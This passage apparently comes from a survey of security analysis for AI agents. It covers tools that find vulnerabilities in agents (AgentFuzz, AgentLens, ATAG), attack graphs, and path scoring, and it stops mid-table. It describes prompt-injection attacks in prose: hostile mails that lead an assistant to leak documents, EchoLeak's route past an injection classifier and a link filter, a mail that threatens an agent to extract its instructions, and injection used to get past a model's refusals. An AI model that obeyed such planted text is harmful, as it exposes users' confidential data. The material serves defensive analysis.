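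In one of its standard examples, CISA lets suppliers declare that a flaw is not in the execution path if it is in an operating-system utility that sits in the container but that the application never uses. This is reasonable for fixed software, but not for an agent that can write and run its own commands. CISA warns that an attacker may be able to divert the path of execution, and a tool that runs code makes that much easier.

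L is now reachable, but it may not be worth fixing first. An attacker who gets the assistant to follow instructions in a malicious email can make it run harmful code without using L. If L only lets an attacker run code in the same container with the same permissions, it gives this attacker nothing new. L matters more if it grants extra permissions or bypasses a restriction on what the generated code may do.

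An attacker could also reach L without prompt injection. If the flawed library reads a common file format, an employee might ask the assistant to convert an attachment, and the model might write code that opens the file with that library. A hostile file could then exploit L while the model did what the employee asked. In that case L lies on a path from an outside email to the company's documents, and the team has good reason to patch or remove the library quickly.

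The operator should also run the generated code in a separate container with few libraries, no confidential documents and no access to outside addresses. This would protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Restricting the code inside the existing container gives weaker protection. Liu and colleagues confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in open-source agents. To exploit five of them, they had to escape restrictions on the code the agent could run, and they succeeded each time.

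### Testing agents by running them

AgentFuzz, built by Liu and colleagues, checks routes by trying them. It finds the dangerous operations in an agent's source code and traces the calls to them backwards as far as it can. The function names along the way usually indicate what a tool is for, so a language model can write an ordinary request that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz runs the agent, records how close the request came to the dangerous operation, and revises the wording. When a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts harmless test data and checks whether that data reaches it too.

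AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the code performs a dangerous operation, in the same 20 agents on which LLMSmith raised 332 false alarms. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, all of them real. The researchers could exploit 14 of the 34 only by using prompt injection to get past the model's instructions or its own refusals, so those defences had not made the flaws unreachable.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of known vulnerabilities, but they built the list of known vulnerabilities from the findings of AgentFuzz and LLMSmith. A better check is their manual review of 83 places that AgentFuzz had cleared, one of which was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities across all the agents, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case. Exploiting the vulnerability it missed took two interactions, because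 the agent stored harmful text in one and used it in the next.

Zhang and colleagues' Agent Audit takes the opposite approach and analyzes the agent without running it. Alongside its taint analysis, it checks configuration files for exposed passwords, missing isolation and overly broad file access. It can therefore find permission problems like S, which may involve no flawed line of code, provided the setting appears in a file it can read. On its developers' own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 vulnerabilities with six false alarms, while the general-purpose scanner Semgrep found 10.

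Agent Audit's main weakness is that it traces data only within a single function, while attacks on agents often pass through several tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions AgentRaft, which builds call graphs across tools to find data that an agent exposes too widely.

### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It reads an agent's code and configuration to work out possible routes, then runs the agent to see which of them work. It assumes that the auditor has full access to the source code and can test the agent before release.

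AgentLens first builds a graph of the agent's components, such as its tools, memory and connection to the model. The links show which components call each other, pass data or control what happens next. AgentLens then marks weak components, using public vulnerability reports and a code scan by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It also records guardrails, such as input checks, permission checks and requests for human approval, because these can block a route that otherwise looks open.

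Next, it searches for paths from places where untrusted content can enter to operations that could do harm. It drops any path contained in a longer one, and keeps only one path where several share the same entry, operation and weaknesses. A formula based on severity and length can rank the remaining paths, but the researchers had time to test them all. For each path, a language model writes test input and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks for a violation that the researchers defined in advance, and security experts review the results.

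The researchers tested five popular open-source agents for software development:

| Agent | Weak nodes | Paths kept | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The number of weak nodes was a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities. Goose had almost ten times as many weak nodes as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities. The average number of weak nodes per path reported by Lv and colleagues implies that at most 143 of the 535 were on any path they kept. A team could reasonably check those first and leave the rest, nearly three quarters of the list, for later. The rest may not all be harmless, because the graph may lack links.

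One of the confirmed vulnerabilities in Aider shows why the path matters. One function picks up web addresses from the conversation, and another fetches the pages. Neither checks whether an address belongs to an internal service that outsiders should not be able to reach. Aider asks the user to confirm each request, but this step does not check the destination either, so a request to an internal address can still get through.

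To test AgentLens against known answers, the researchers collected 20 published vulnerabilities in the agent OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Its model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. But without the rest of AgentLens, the model found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so most of the success seems to come from the method. The five missed flaws suggest that AgentLens may have missed some in the other agents too, though nobody knows how many.

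Lv and colleagues also compared the three tools on the agent framework Langflow, where AgentLens found 11 confirmed vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz three and Agent Audit none. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. The researchers ran the comparison themselves, and a different set-up might have helped the older tools. Still, Agent Audit's zero on Langflow is far below the 40 out of 42 it scored on its developers' own benchmark. Some of its Langflow alarms involved dummy passwords in test files, which a scanner can easily mistake for real ones if it never runs the program.

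An outsider cannot always reach the vulnerabilities confirmed in this study. AgentLens counts the user's own requests as a possible source of untrusted content. In one of the published MetaGPT flaws, the user supplies the path to a file that the agent should not read. This is serious on a shared server but much less so on a developer's own laptop. AgentLens also generated the user's side of the test conversations. In the Aider case, this included a request to fetch the harmful address, so the test establishes that the route works but does not measure how often a real user would make such a request.

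### What a failed test shows

A successful test proves that a route exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the test may have been poor. AgentFuzz produced 30 opening requests for Aider, and none reached a dangerous operation. A team that treated this as evidence of safety would have missed the eight vulnerabilities that AgentLens confirmed. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with tailored opening requests, but only 19 in the same agents with generic ones.

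The model may also behave differently on the next attempt. Lv and colleagues generated and ran the tests for Aider five times using the same graph. They confirmed seven vulnerabilities in each of four runs and eight in the other. This is fairly stable, but a single run can miss something another would find. Liu and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. That makes tests easier to compare, but an operator whose deployed system uses a different temperature would also need to test at that setting.

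The mail assistant obeys 5% of hostile mails (I1). If a tester sends 20 such mails and each attempt is independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The tester would need to send 59 for a 95% chance of at least one success. Five failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, since even one that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about one time in 20. A real attacker can also keep changing the wording, so the risk is higher than repeated tests of one mail would suggest.

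The team should find out why a test failed before it moves a finding down the list. If the document search has no permission to open a file, rewording the mail will not help the attacker, and the finding can stay low until somebody changes the permission. If the model declined, the route is still open, so the team should record how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, and keep the finding on the list even if none did.

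## Attack paths and attack graphs

An attacker usually has to exploit several flaws and settings one after another, though some can substitute for others. An attack path is a sequence of these steps from an exposed point to an outcome the operator wants to prevent. An attack graph combines all known attack paths in one diagram and includes the conditions each step needs.

### Attack trees

An older form of the diagram is the attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. An attacker could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud, so these two conditions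 form an AND node.

An analyst who estimates the cost of each lowest-level step can calculate the cost of the whole attack. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. The value of a fix depends on what else the attacker could do. If the owner pays this person more, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats.

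Schneier also draws a tree for reading mail encrypted with the program PGP. It includes attacks much easier than breaking the encryption key, such as recording what the victim types. People worried about the length of PGP's keys, but a longer key would have helped about as much as patching finding L in the mail assistant. The method depends on the analyst's imagination, and Schneier concedes that an analyst can always forget an attack.

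### Why state graphs grow too large

Red teams, which attack a network on its owner's behalf, used to draw attack graphs by hand. Sheyner and colleagues found this impractical above a hundred nodes and automated it in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002) using model checking, which tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. The analyst describes the network as a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the attacker can run programs on the web server, and each attack as a change to those facts. An ordinary model checker stops at the first sequence of changes that breaks a safety rule, but Sheyner's tool finds every such sequence. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as all the paths that end with the intruder succeeding.

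The result is a state graph, in which every node is a snapshot of the whole network. If *n* true-or-false facts describe the network, there are up to 2ⁿ snapshots. If an attacker can take ten independent steps in any order, the graph needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes to cover every combination of completed steps, and it contains 10! = 3,628,800 routes that differ only in the order of the steps.

Even small networks could produce very large attack graphs. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test with five machines and eight kinds of attack that took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) describes running Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, which produced a graph with 10 million links.

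A condition-based attack graph avoids this explosion by giving each fact its own node. The ten independent steps need only ten nodes for their results, whatever order they happen in. For the five-machine network, Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes, one for each true-or-false value in the original description. Ou, Boyer and McQueen write that a state graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and their own graph "why the attack can happen". Their graph is more useful for choosing repairs because it links each thing the attacker gains to the settings and flaws that allowed it.

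This saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that no step an attacker takes rules out another. Ammann and colleagues admit exceptions, such as an attack that uses up the only free port on a machine, but they argue that a clever attacker can usually work around them. They don't consider attackers who get caught. If a failed hostile mail alerts the mail assistant's operator, who then blocks the sender, the graph overestimates the attacker's options, which is an error a defender can tolerate.

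A small graph can contain a huge number of paths. An early version of the tool MulVAL, which listed paths one by one, failed for this reason on a real network of 20 machines. Analysing the graph itself is therefore better than listing every path through it.

### How MulVAL builds a graph from rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) separates the facts about a particular network from general rules about how attacks work. Scanners supply most of the facts, such as which machines have which vulnerabilities, and firewall settings supply others, such as which machines may contact each other. The administrator states who may read or change which data, and MulVAL searches for ways an attacker could break that policy.

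One of its rules states that an attacker can run any code on a machine, with the privileges of a program there, if all of these conditions hold:

- the program has a known vulnerability
- attackers can use the vulnerability from another machine to gain the program's privileges
- the program runs with those privileges and listens for network traffic on a certain port
- the attacker can send traffic to that port
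- the attacker comes from a part of the network where malicious users may be

The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of the next. Under a second rule, an attacker who can run code on one machine can send traffic to any other machine that the network lets it contact. In the example from the 2006 paper, an attacker takes over a public web server through a published flaw. From there, the attacker can change files on an internal file server by exploiting its file-sharing software or by using a file-sharing setting that is too permissive. The attacker can then plant a malicious program for an employee's workstation to run. Patching the file-sharing software would leave the permissive setting in place, and a team that looked only at software vulnerabilities could miss it.

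Each MulVAL rule works as an AND node, and several rules with the same conclusion form an OR node. Ou and colleagues call their graph a special case of Schneier's attack tree. The main advance is that software builds the graph. Adding a newly published vulnerability normally requires a new fact but no new rule. The 2006 version could handle a fully connected network of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

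MulVAL's original rules fit the mail assistant badly, because the assistant's operator has to prevent leaks and the 2005 version had no rules for exploiting flaws that only leak or alter data. Those rules were missing because the vulnerability database MulVAL used did not specify which data a flaw affected. Ou and colleagues thought the omission acceptable, since 84% of the vulnerabilities in that database either gave attackers more privileges or did nothing except shut a service down.

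The 2006 version also requires every cause of an attack to be a true-or-false statement about the system's configuration. Findings S and O meet this requirement, but I1 does not, because the assistant obeys some hostile emails and ignores most of them.

### The mail assistant's graph

The graph for the mail assistant starts from two facts. Anyone can send the assistant mail, and anyone can publish a web page that it might open. Four rules lead from there to the leak:

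1. An attacker can direct the assistant if it obeys a hostile mail (I1) or a hostile page (I2).
2. An attacker who directs the assistant can make it retrieve a confidential document if the document search has permission to read that document (S).
3. The attacker can then get a request containing the document approved if the checking model passes the bad action (C).
4. The approved request delivers the document to the attacker if requests may go to any outside address (O).

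Put together, these give:

Leak = (I1 or I2) and S and C and O

There are two paths, I1–S–C–O and I2–S–C–O. L is on neither, because no rule connects it to the leak. The graph therefore shows directly what effect each repair would have.

| Condition removed | Route from mail | Route from web page |
|---|---|---|
| L | Open | Open |
| I1 only | Closed | Open |
| I2 only | Open | Closed |
| I1 and I2 | Closed | Closed |
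| S | Closed | Closed |
| C | Closed | Closed |
| O | Closed | Closed |

S, C and O are choke points, which are steps or conditions that many paths share, so removing one breaks every path that shares it. I1 and I2 are not choke points, because an attacker who can no longer use mail can still try a web page.

A condition is removed only if it can never hold, and many repairs don't achieve that. Suppose the operator limits the document search to files that the mail's recipient may open. This protects most of the company's documents, but a hostile mail to the finance director could still leak whatever the director may read. To remove S completely, the operator has to keep every confidential document out of the search. C is even harder to remove, because it can still hold if the checking model passes just one bad action in a thousand.

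### Finding the cheapest set of repairs

A cut is a set of conditions whose removal breaks every path. The mail assistant has four cuts with no unnecessary conditions: S alone, C alone, O alone, and I1 with I2. A minimum cut has the fewest conditions or, if the team assigns a cost to each repair, the lowest total cost.

The two measures can give different answers. Suppose that restricting outside addresses would take eight days of work and restricting the search would take twelve, while disconnecting the assistant from outside mail and from the web would take three days each. The cut that takes the least work is then to disconnect both, which takes six days, but the assistant could no longer read most of the company's mail. A comparison of repairs should therefore include the usefulness the system loses as well as the days of work.

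A team can compare the options for six findings by hand, but larger systems are much harder. If each repair removed only one link, standard algorithms would find the minimum cut quickly. In practice, one patch or changed permission often removes links in many places. Choosing the smallest set of repairs that together block every path is then equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, as *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, describe the problem as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Forty possible repairs already give about 1.1 trillion combinations.

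Teams can instead approximate the smallest set of repairs with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the repair that breaks the most remaining paths. The algorithm can select more repairs than necessary. Suppose there are six paths and three possible repairs. The first repair breaks paths 1, 2 and 3, the second breaks 4, 5 and 6, and the third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy algorithm starts with the third because it breaks four paths, and then needs both of the others to break paths 1 and 6, even though the first two repairs would have been enough. Jha, Sheyner and Wing prove a limit on how far their greedy algorithm can fall short, so it is usable when an exact answer would take too long.

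### ATAG and systems of several agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents divide the work. It records which agents pass data to each other, and whether they do so directly or through a shared memory, much as MulVAL records which machines can contact each other. It also records which agent receives the user's request, which one delivers the result, what tools each agent has and which agents use the internet. For each agent, it lists the underlying model, the known attacks on that model and any protections the agent lacks.

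No public database of attacks on particular models existed to supply these facts, so the researchers started one. At publication it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record gives the attack, the model version, the tools and permissions involved, the kind of harm, a severity score and, where known, the attack success rate. One record covers an attack on Llama 3 Instruct 8B that poisons a document collection to extract private data, with a 64% success rate. Another covers an attack that makes GPT-4o mini reveal its instructions, and gives no success rate. Because the database has little more than one record per model version, a missing attack hardly shows that a model resists it.

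ATAG's rules resemble MulVAL's. Under one, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's request, its model has a recorded weakness to a certain attack, and nothing checks its input. Other rules describe how the attack spreads from agent to agent.

The first test application plans trips with three agents that run in sequence. The first works out the destination from the traveller's request, the second researches it online, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a line to the request recommending a travel blog. The second agent visits the blog, where hidden text praises a location the attacker has chosen, and the third agent adds that location to the itinerary. ATAG's graph has one path with three steps: prompt injection in the first agent, unsafe use of the internet by the second, and misinformation from the third. The attack requires getting text into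 the traveller's own request, and the case description does not explain how an outsider would do this.

The second application answers email, so it is closer to the mail assistant. An orchestrating agent assigns work to four others, which fetch the mail, sort it into categories, rank it by urgency and write replies. The attacker sends a mail that threatens the sorting agent with termination and asks for its instructions, and the writing agent includes them in a reply. A second mail, presented as an urgent task, asks for a list of recent messages marked as sensitive. The writing agent searches the mailbox and sends the subjects, senders and opening words to the attacker.

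The ATAG paper concludes that ATAG captured every attack the researchers demonstrated, but they wrote the rules to describe those attacks. The test therefore shows that such a graph can represent attacks across several agents, but not that ATAG would find a path nobody had thought of.

The rules can also lead a team to make repairs that would not work. The published rule for leaking mailbox data requires the writing agent to be vulnerable to leaking its instructions as well, as happened in the first mail. A team that followed the graph could conclude that keeping the instructions secret would protect the mailbox. But the first mail only helped the attacker plan. It was not a necessary step, because an attacker who guessed well could start with the second.

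ATAG also records "this model is vulnerable to this attack" as a plain fact. The database has a column for the success rate, but the fact that ATAG passes to its rules does not include it, so an attack that works 64% of the time and one that works 1% of the time produce the same graph. (ATAG brings the rates back when it scores the paths.)

MulVAL's facts about conventional software have a firmer basis, since a given version of a program either contains a flaw or does not. ATAG also treats protections as all-or-nothing, so its prompt injection rule does not apply to any agent that has an input check. EchoLeak, an attack on a widely used commercial assistant, got past such a check.

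### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a six-link attack path through which researchers at Aim Labs could extract that material by sending a single email from outside the company.

| Link | Protection in place | Why the attack got through |
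|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to mailbox | None against ordinary mail | Anyone may write to an employee |
| Mailbox to the model's input | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The mail read like instructions to its human recipient |
| Model to company data | None at this point | Copilot's job is to read this data |
| Model's reply to the user's browser | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed one way of writing them |
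| Browser to a Microsoft service | A list of sites from which the browser may load images | The service was on the list |
| Microsoft service to the attacker's server | None that stopped the request | The service fetched outside addresses on request |

The reply contained an image whose web address included the stolen data, so the data left the company when the browser tried to load the image. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the mail or click anything. The attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the mail, and the researchers wrote the mail to match many likely questions.

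EchoLeak's path resembles the mail assistant's. An outsider's text reaches the model (I1), the model can read confidential material (S), a check passes something it should have stopped (C), and data has a way out (O). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reduces EchoLeak and a dozen similar attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His list omits the checks, which fits EchoLeak because the researchers bypassed all of them.

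EchoLeak also shows how a repair to O can fail. Microsoft had already restricted the browser to loading images from a list of approved services, and a graph that ended at this list would have shown the way out as closed. But the researchers found two approved services that passed requests on to other servers. The one in SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while the one in Teams did not require this step. Removing SharePoint from the list would have left the Teams route open. An operator who restricts the mail assistant to approved addresses therefore has to check what each approved site does with the data it receives.

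Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reports. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. He adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack. A customer who had drawn the full attack path would have understood the danger but could have removed it only by giving up Copilot or the data it reads.

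### EchoLeak's scores

EchoLeak's CVE number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's entire description, copied in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is one sentence about a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It does not mention mail, images or the approved services. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 (critical), as listed in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the entry in the US national vulnerability database, gives 7.5 (high).

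Both scores are based on a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They differ in two metrics. Microsoft rates the scope as changed, which alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. Microsoft also records a low loss of integrity, where the other score has none, and this accounts for the rest of the difference. Ravia claims a complete compromise of data integrity, although the attack he describes copies documents without altering them.

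The two imagined scorers of I1 also disagreed over scope, but the attack path is the same either way. Neither score includes two facts a defender needs to know: outside mail and confidential files appear together in the model's input, and the browser will send a request the model has written.

CISA also changed its SSVC assessment of the technical impact from "partial" on 11 June 2025 to "total" by 14 June, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. In both versions, CISA reported no known exploitation of the flaw and judged that an attacker could automate exploitation.

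In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another information-leak flaw in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) scores it 9.3, with the same value as EchoLeak on every base metric, and Microsoft's descriptions of the two flaws are nearly the same. The flaws may still share most of an attack path or almost none of it, so an operator can't tell from the published scores and descriptions whether a single restriction would have stopped both.

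## Scoring a whole path and testing the order

An attack graph shows which paths exist, but a team that cannot break them all has to decide which to break first. Researchers have proposed rules that rank paths by giving each one a single number. Three recent rules for AI systems can rank the same two paths in opposite orders.

### Three rules and two paths

ATAG, the extension of MulVAL by Gandhi and colleagues, scores a path by multiplying the attack success rates recorded for each step in their database. If several attacks lead to the same intermediate result, ATAG uses the one with the highest score.

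Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score a path by its hardest step. They rate each step with the exploitability part of the CVSS formula. The path gets the lowest of these ratings if the attacker needs every step, and the highest if any one step is enough. They add the damage only once, at the attacker's goal, because adding it at each step would count the same damage repeatedly.

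AgentLens, the auditing tool by Lv and colleagues, gives each path a priority:

Priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the sum of its weaknesses' scores, divided by the largest such sum in the same system. Its length is likewise a fraction of the longest path's length. More weaknesses raise the path's priority, while more components lower it because they make the target harder to reach. Lv and colleagues write that they set the two weights empirically, but report no results for other weights.

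The table compares the rules on two paths. Path X has two steps that each succeed half the time, and path Y has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time. Every step has one weakness, and all the weaknesses are equally severe. Nagaraja and Bahsi would use CVSS ratings instead of success rates, so the table applies their rule to the success rates only for comparison.

| Rule | Path X | Path Y | Ranked first |
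|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG: multiply the steps | 0.25 | 0.078 | X |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi: take the hardest step | 0.50 | 0.60 | Y |
| AgentLens: severity minus length | 0.16 | 0.40 | Y |

Under the AgentLens rule, Y has the highest total severity and the greatest length, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. X has two fifths of Y's severity and length, so it scores 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16. When all the weaknesses are equally severe, the longer path always scores higher, because each extra step adds more to the score for severity than it subtracts for length.

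The AgentLens order also depends on the other paths on the list. Suppose the team finds a third path with five steps and three such weaknesses at each step. The largest total severity is now three times as high, so X drops to −0.03 and Y to −0.07. X moves ahead of Y, although neither path has changed.

### What each number can mean

The product has the clearest meaning. If each rate is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have succeeded, the product is the chance that one attempt completes the path. That is one attempt in four for X and about one in 13 for Y. If the attacker can repeat a failed step without starting again, X takes four tries on average and Y a little over eight, so X is still easier.

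Counting an attacker's tries measures effort rather than probability. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, an early paper by Phillips and Swiler from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a system that lets analysts search for paths by either measure.

Rates of the right kind are hard to get, however. Gandhi and colleagues note that most papers on attacks test a language model outside any application. Rates measured separately for each step don't determine how often the whole path succeeds, but the path can't succeed more often than its least likely step. X can therefore succeed at most 50% of the time and Y at most 60%. Y reaches 60% only if its five steps succeed or fail together, for example because all five depend on whether the same model follows the attacker's instructions. In that case Y is the more dangerous path, and multiplying its five rates gives a figure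 almost eight times too low.

The AgentLens number can help an auditor choose which path to test first. It favours paths with many flaws, which suits a search for bugs. It is neither a probability nor a ceiling, and it does not estimate which attack is most likely to work.

The CVSS ratings that Nagaraja and Bahsi use are not probabilities either. FIRST fitted the weights to experts' opinions of severity, so the 0.85 weight for a network attack does not mean that 85% of such attacks succeed.

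Multiplying these ratings would make no sense. Two steps with the easiest possible rating, 3.89, would give a product of 15.1, as if the whole path were easier than either step. Taking the lowest or highest rating avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings. The hardest-step rule is therefore more defensible for an analyst who has only CVSS data.

An analyst who wants real probabilities has to ask experts or watch attackers. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, did both for conventional software, using a cyber defence exercise. They asked experts how much three circumstances affect an attack's success: the attacker's access, a memory protection that stops planted code from running, and whether exploits exist for flaws that CVSS rates medium or high. ATAG's database has a single success rate for each attack and model,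 so it cannot show how the rate changes with such circumstances.

### How the rule changes the value of a repair

Suppose the mail assistant receives 1,000 hostile mails and opens 1,000 hostile pages. The broad search permission (S) and the unrestricted outside addresses (O) always hold, so a leak depends only on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions and whether the checking model passes the resulting action. If the checking model passes 10% of the actions these particular attacks cause, a hostile mail leads to a leak with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and a hostile page with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The operator should then expect seven leaks, five from mails and two from pages.

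| Repair | Expected leaks | Hardest-step score of the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.05 |
| Assistant never obeys hostile mail (I1) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Assistant never obeys hostile pages (I2) | 5 | 0.05 |
| Checking model's error rate halved (C) | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| S or O removed | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give S and O the greatest value. But halving the checking model's error rate prevents half the leaks and leaves the hardest-step score unchanged, because the assistant already obeys only 5% of hostile mails. The hardest-step rule gives no credit for a second layer of defence until it is stronger than the first, so it is a poor guide for a team that wants several imperfect defences.

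### Counting a shared step twice

Multiplication can also go wrong, because one early step often contributes to several later ones. ATAG's rules for the email application, in which an attacker steals data from a mailbox, include six steps:

1. The orchestrating agent accepts an injected instruction.
2. The fetching agent brings in the hostile mail, which requires step 1.
3. The sorting agent gives in to a threat in the mail, which requires step 2.
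4. The writing agent leaks its instructions, which requires steps 1 and 3.
5. The sorting agent puts the mail in the wrong category, which requires step 2.
6. The writing agent leaks mailbox data, which requires steps 1, 4 and 5.

Suppose each step succeeds half the time once its requirements are met. Under these rules the attacker needs all six steps, so the chance of a leak is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

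ATAG gets a different answer because it multiplies the scores of everything a step requires, and those scores already include the earlier steps. Step 1 enters the final product once directly, once through step 5 and twice through step 4. Step 2 enters twice. The result is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which is one-sixteenth of the correct value. A team could therefore rank this path below one that is less likely to succeed, because this path's steps depend more on one another.

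Gandhi and colleagues publish no path scores for their two applications, so the error does not affect any result they report. Their database also has no success rate for the attack in step 4, so anyone scoring this path would have to guess one.

Shared steps can also make an attack look too likely. Suppose an attacker needs a first step and then either of two others, and each of the three succeeds half the time. Each route then has a 25% chance. Both routes fail whenever the first step fails, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. Treating the routes as independent would give 1 − 0.75² = 43.75%. ATAG, which keeps only the better route, would give 25%.

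### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph avoids these errors by giving each condition a probability that depends only on the conditions directly before it, called its parents. Every condition is either true or false. The probability of a complete combination of true and false values is:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each condition contributes exactly one factor, however many routes pass through it. The software finds the probability of a leak by adding the probabilities of all the combinations in which the leak happens. In the email example, the leak happens only if all six steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.5⁶. The example with two routes has three such combinations, because the first step must succeed along with either or both of the later steps. Each has a probability of 0.125, which gives the correct total of 37.5%.

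The operator can update the same graph with new evidence. If the operator finds that the orchestrating agent has accepted the attacker's instruction, the software sets step 1 to true, and the chance of a leak doubles to about 3.1%. The software can also work backwards from a leak to its most likely cause.

This accuracy requires more data and computation. A condition with ten parents can need a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and an exact calculation may take too long on a large graph with many connections. The graph also cannot contain loops, although a real attacker may move back and forth between two machines. The analyst still has to supply the probabilities, and if the success rates are inaccurate, the result will be too, even though the graph combines them correctly.

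### The hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi's study goes further than the other two in comparing sets of defences. It models a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. An orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks, connects the language model to a web application, patient records and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

The method is meant for early development, when a team has no finished system to scan. So for each attack step, the researchers look for a published CVE that describes a similar flaw and borrow its exploitability values. If several fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the values of a related flaw and explain why.

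The paper has a separate tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical care, leaking patient records and disrupting access to the records. In most paths, the attacker first gains a foothold through any one of several preconditions and then carries out the attack.

To inject prompts, for example, the attacker might take over a clinician's account or computer, misuse a legitimate account, steal an access key or intercept web traffic. Taking over the computer is easiest, with an exploitability of 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for the damage to medical care gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

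| Goal | Paths | Paths scoring 7.5 | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical care | 5 | 4 | Intercepted web traffic (5.9) |
| Leak patient records | 3 | 3 | None |
| Disrupt access to records | 7 | 6 | Flooding the model with prompts (6.5) |

Thirteen of the 15 paths therefore tie. Nagaraja and Bahsi's own results thus give little support to their argument that scoring whole paths lets CVSS distinguish between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that CVSS could hardly separate those attacks when it scored them one at a time.

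They attribute the ties to two choices. They concentrated on attacks that arrive over a network and face few obstacles, and they rated one kind of damage as high for each goal and the other two as zero. Because of the second choice, a dangerous change to a patient's treatment scores no higher than an outage. The researchers reply that the trees still show where each path is weak, and that nobody should treat equal scores as equal risks. That is reasonable, but it means the analysis relies mostly on the trees rather than the scores.

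The paper's summary refers to a small number of dominant paths and shared choke points. The scores don't show which paths are dominant, but some steps recur. Prompt injection appears under all three goals, as does the precondition of weak authentication. Weak authentication is not strictly a choke point, because an attacker who wants to disrupt access can get in just as easily through plug-in interfaces that accept unlimited requests. Fixing authentication alone would therefore leave the scores for disrupting access unchanged.

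### Comparing defences by cost

Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four sets of defences on two of the attack paths that lead to interference with medical care. The attacker injects prompts on the first path and tampers with the orchestrator on the second. Each defence has a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), which covers engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users.

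| Defences | Prompt injection: score | Cost levels | Orchestrator: score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
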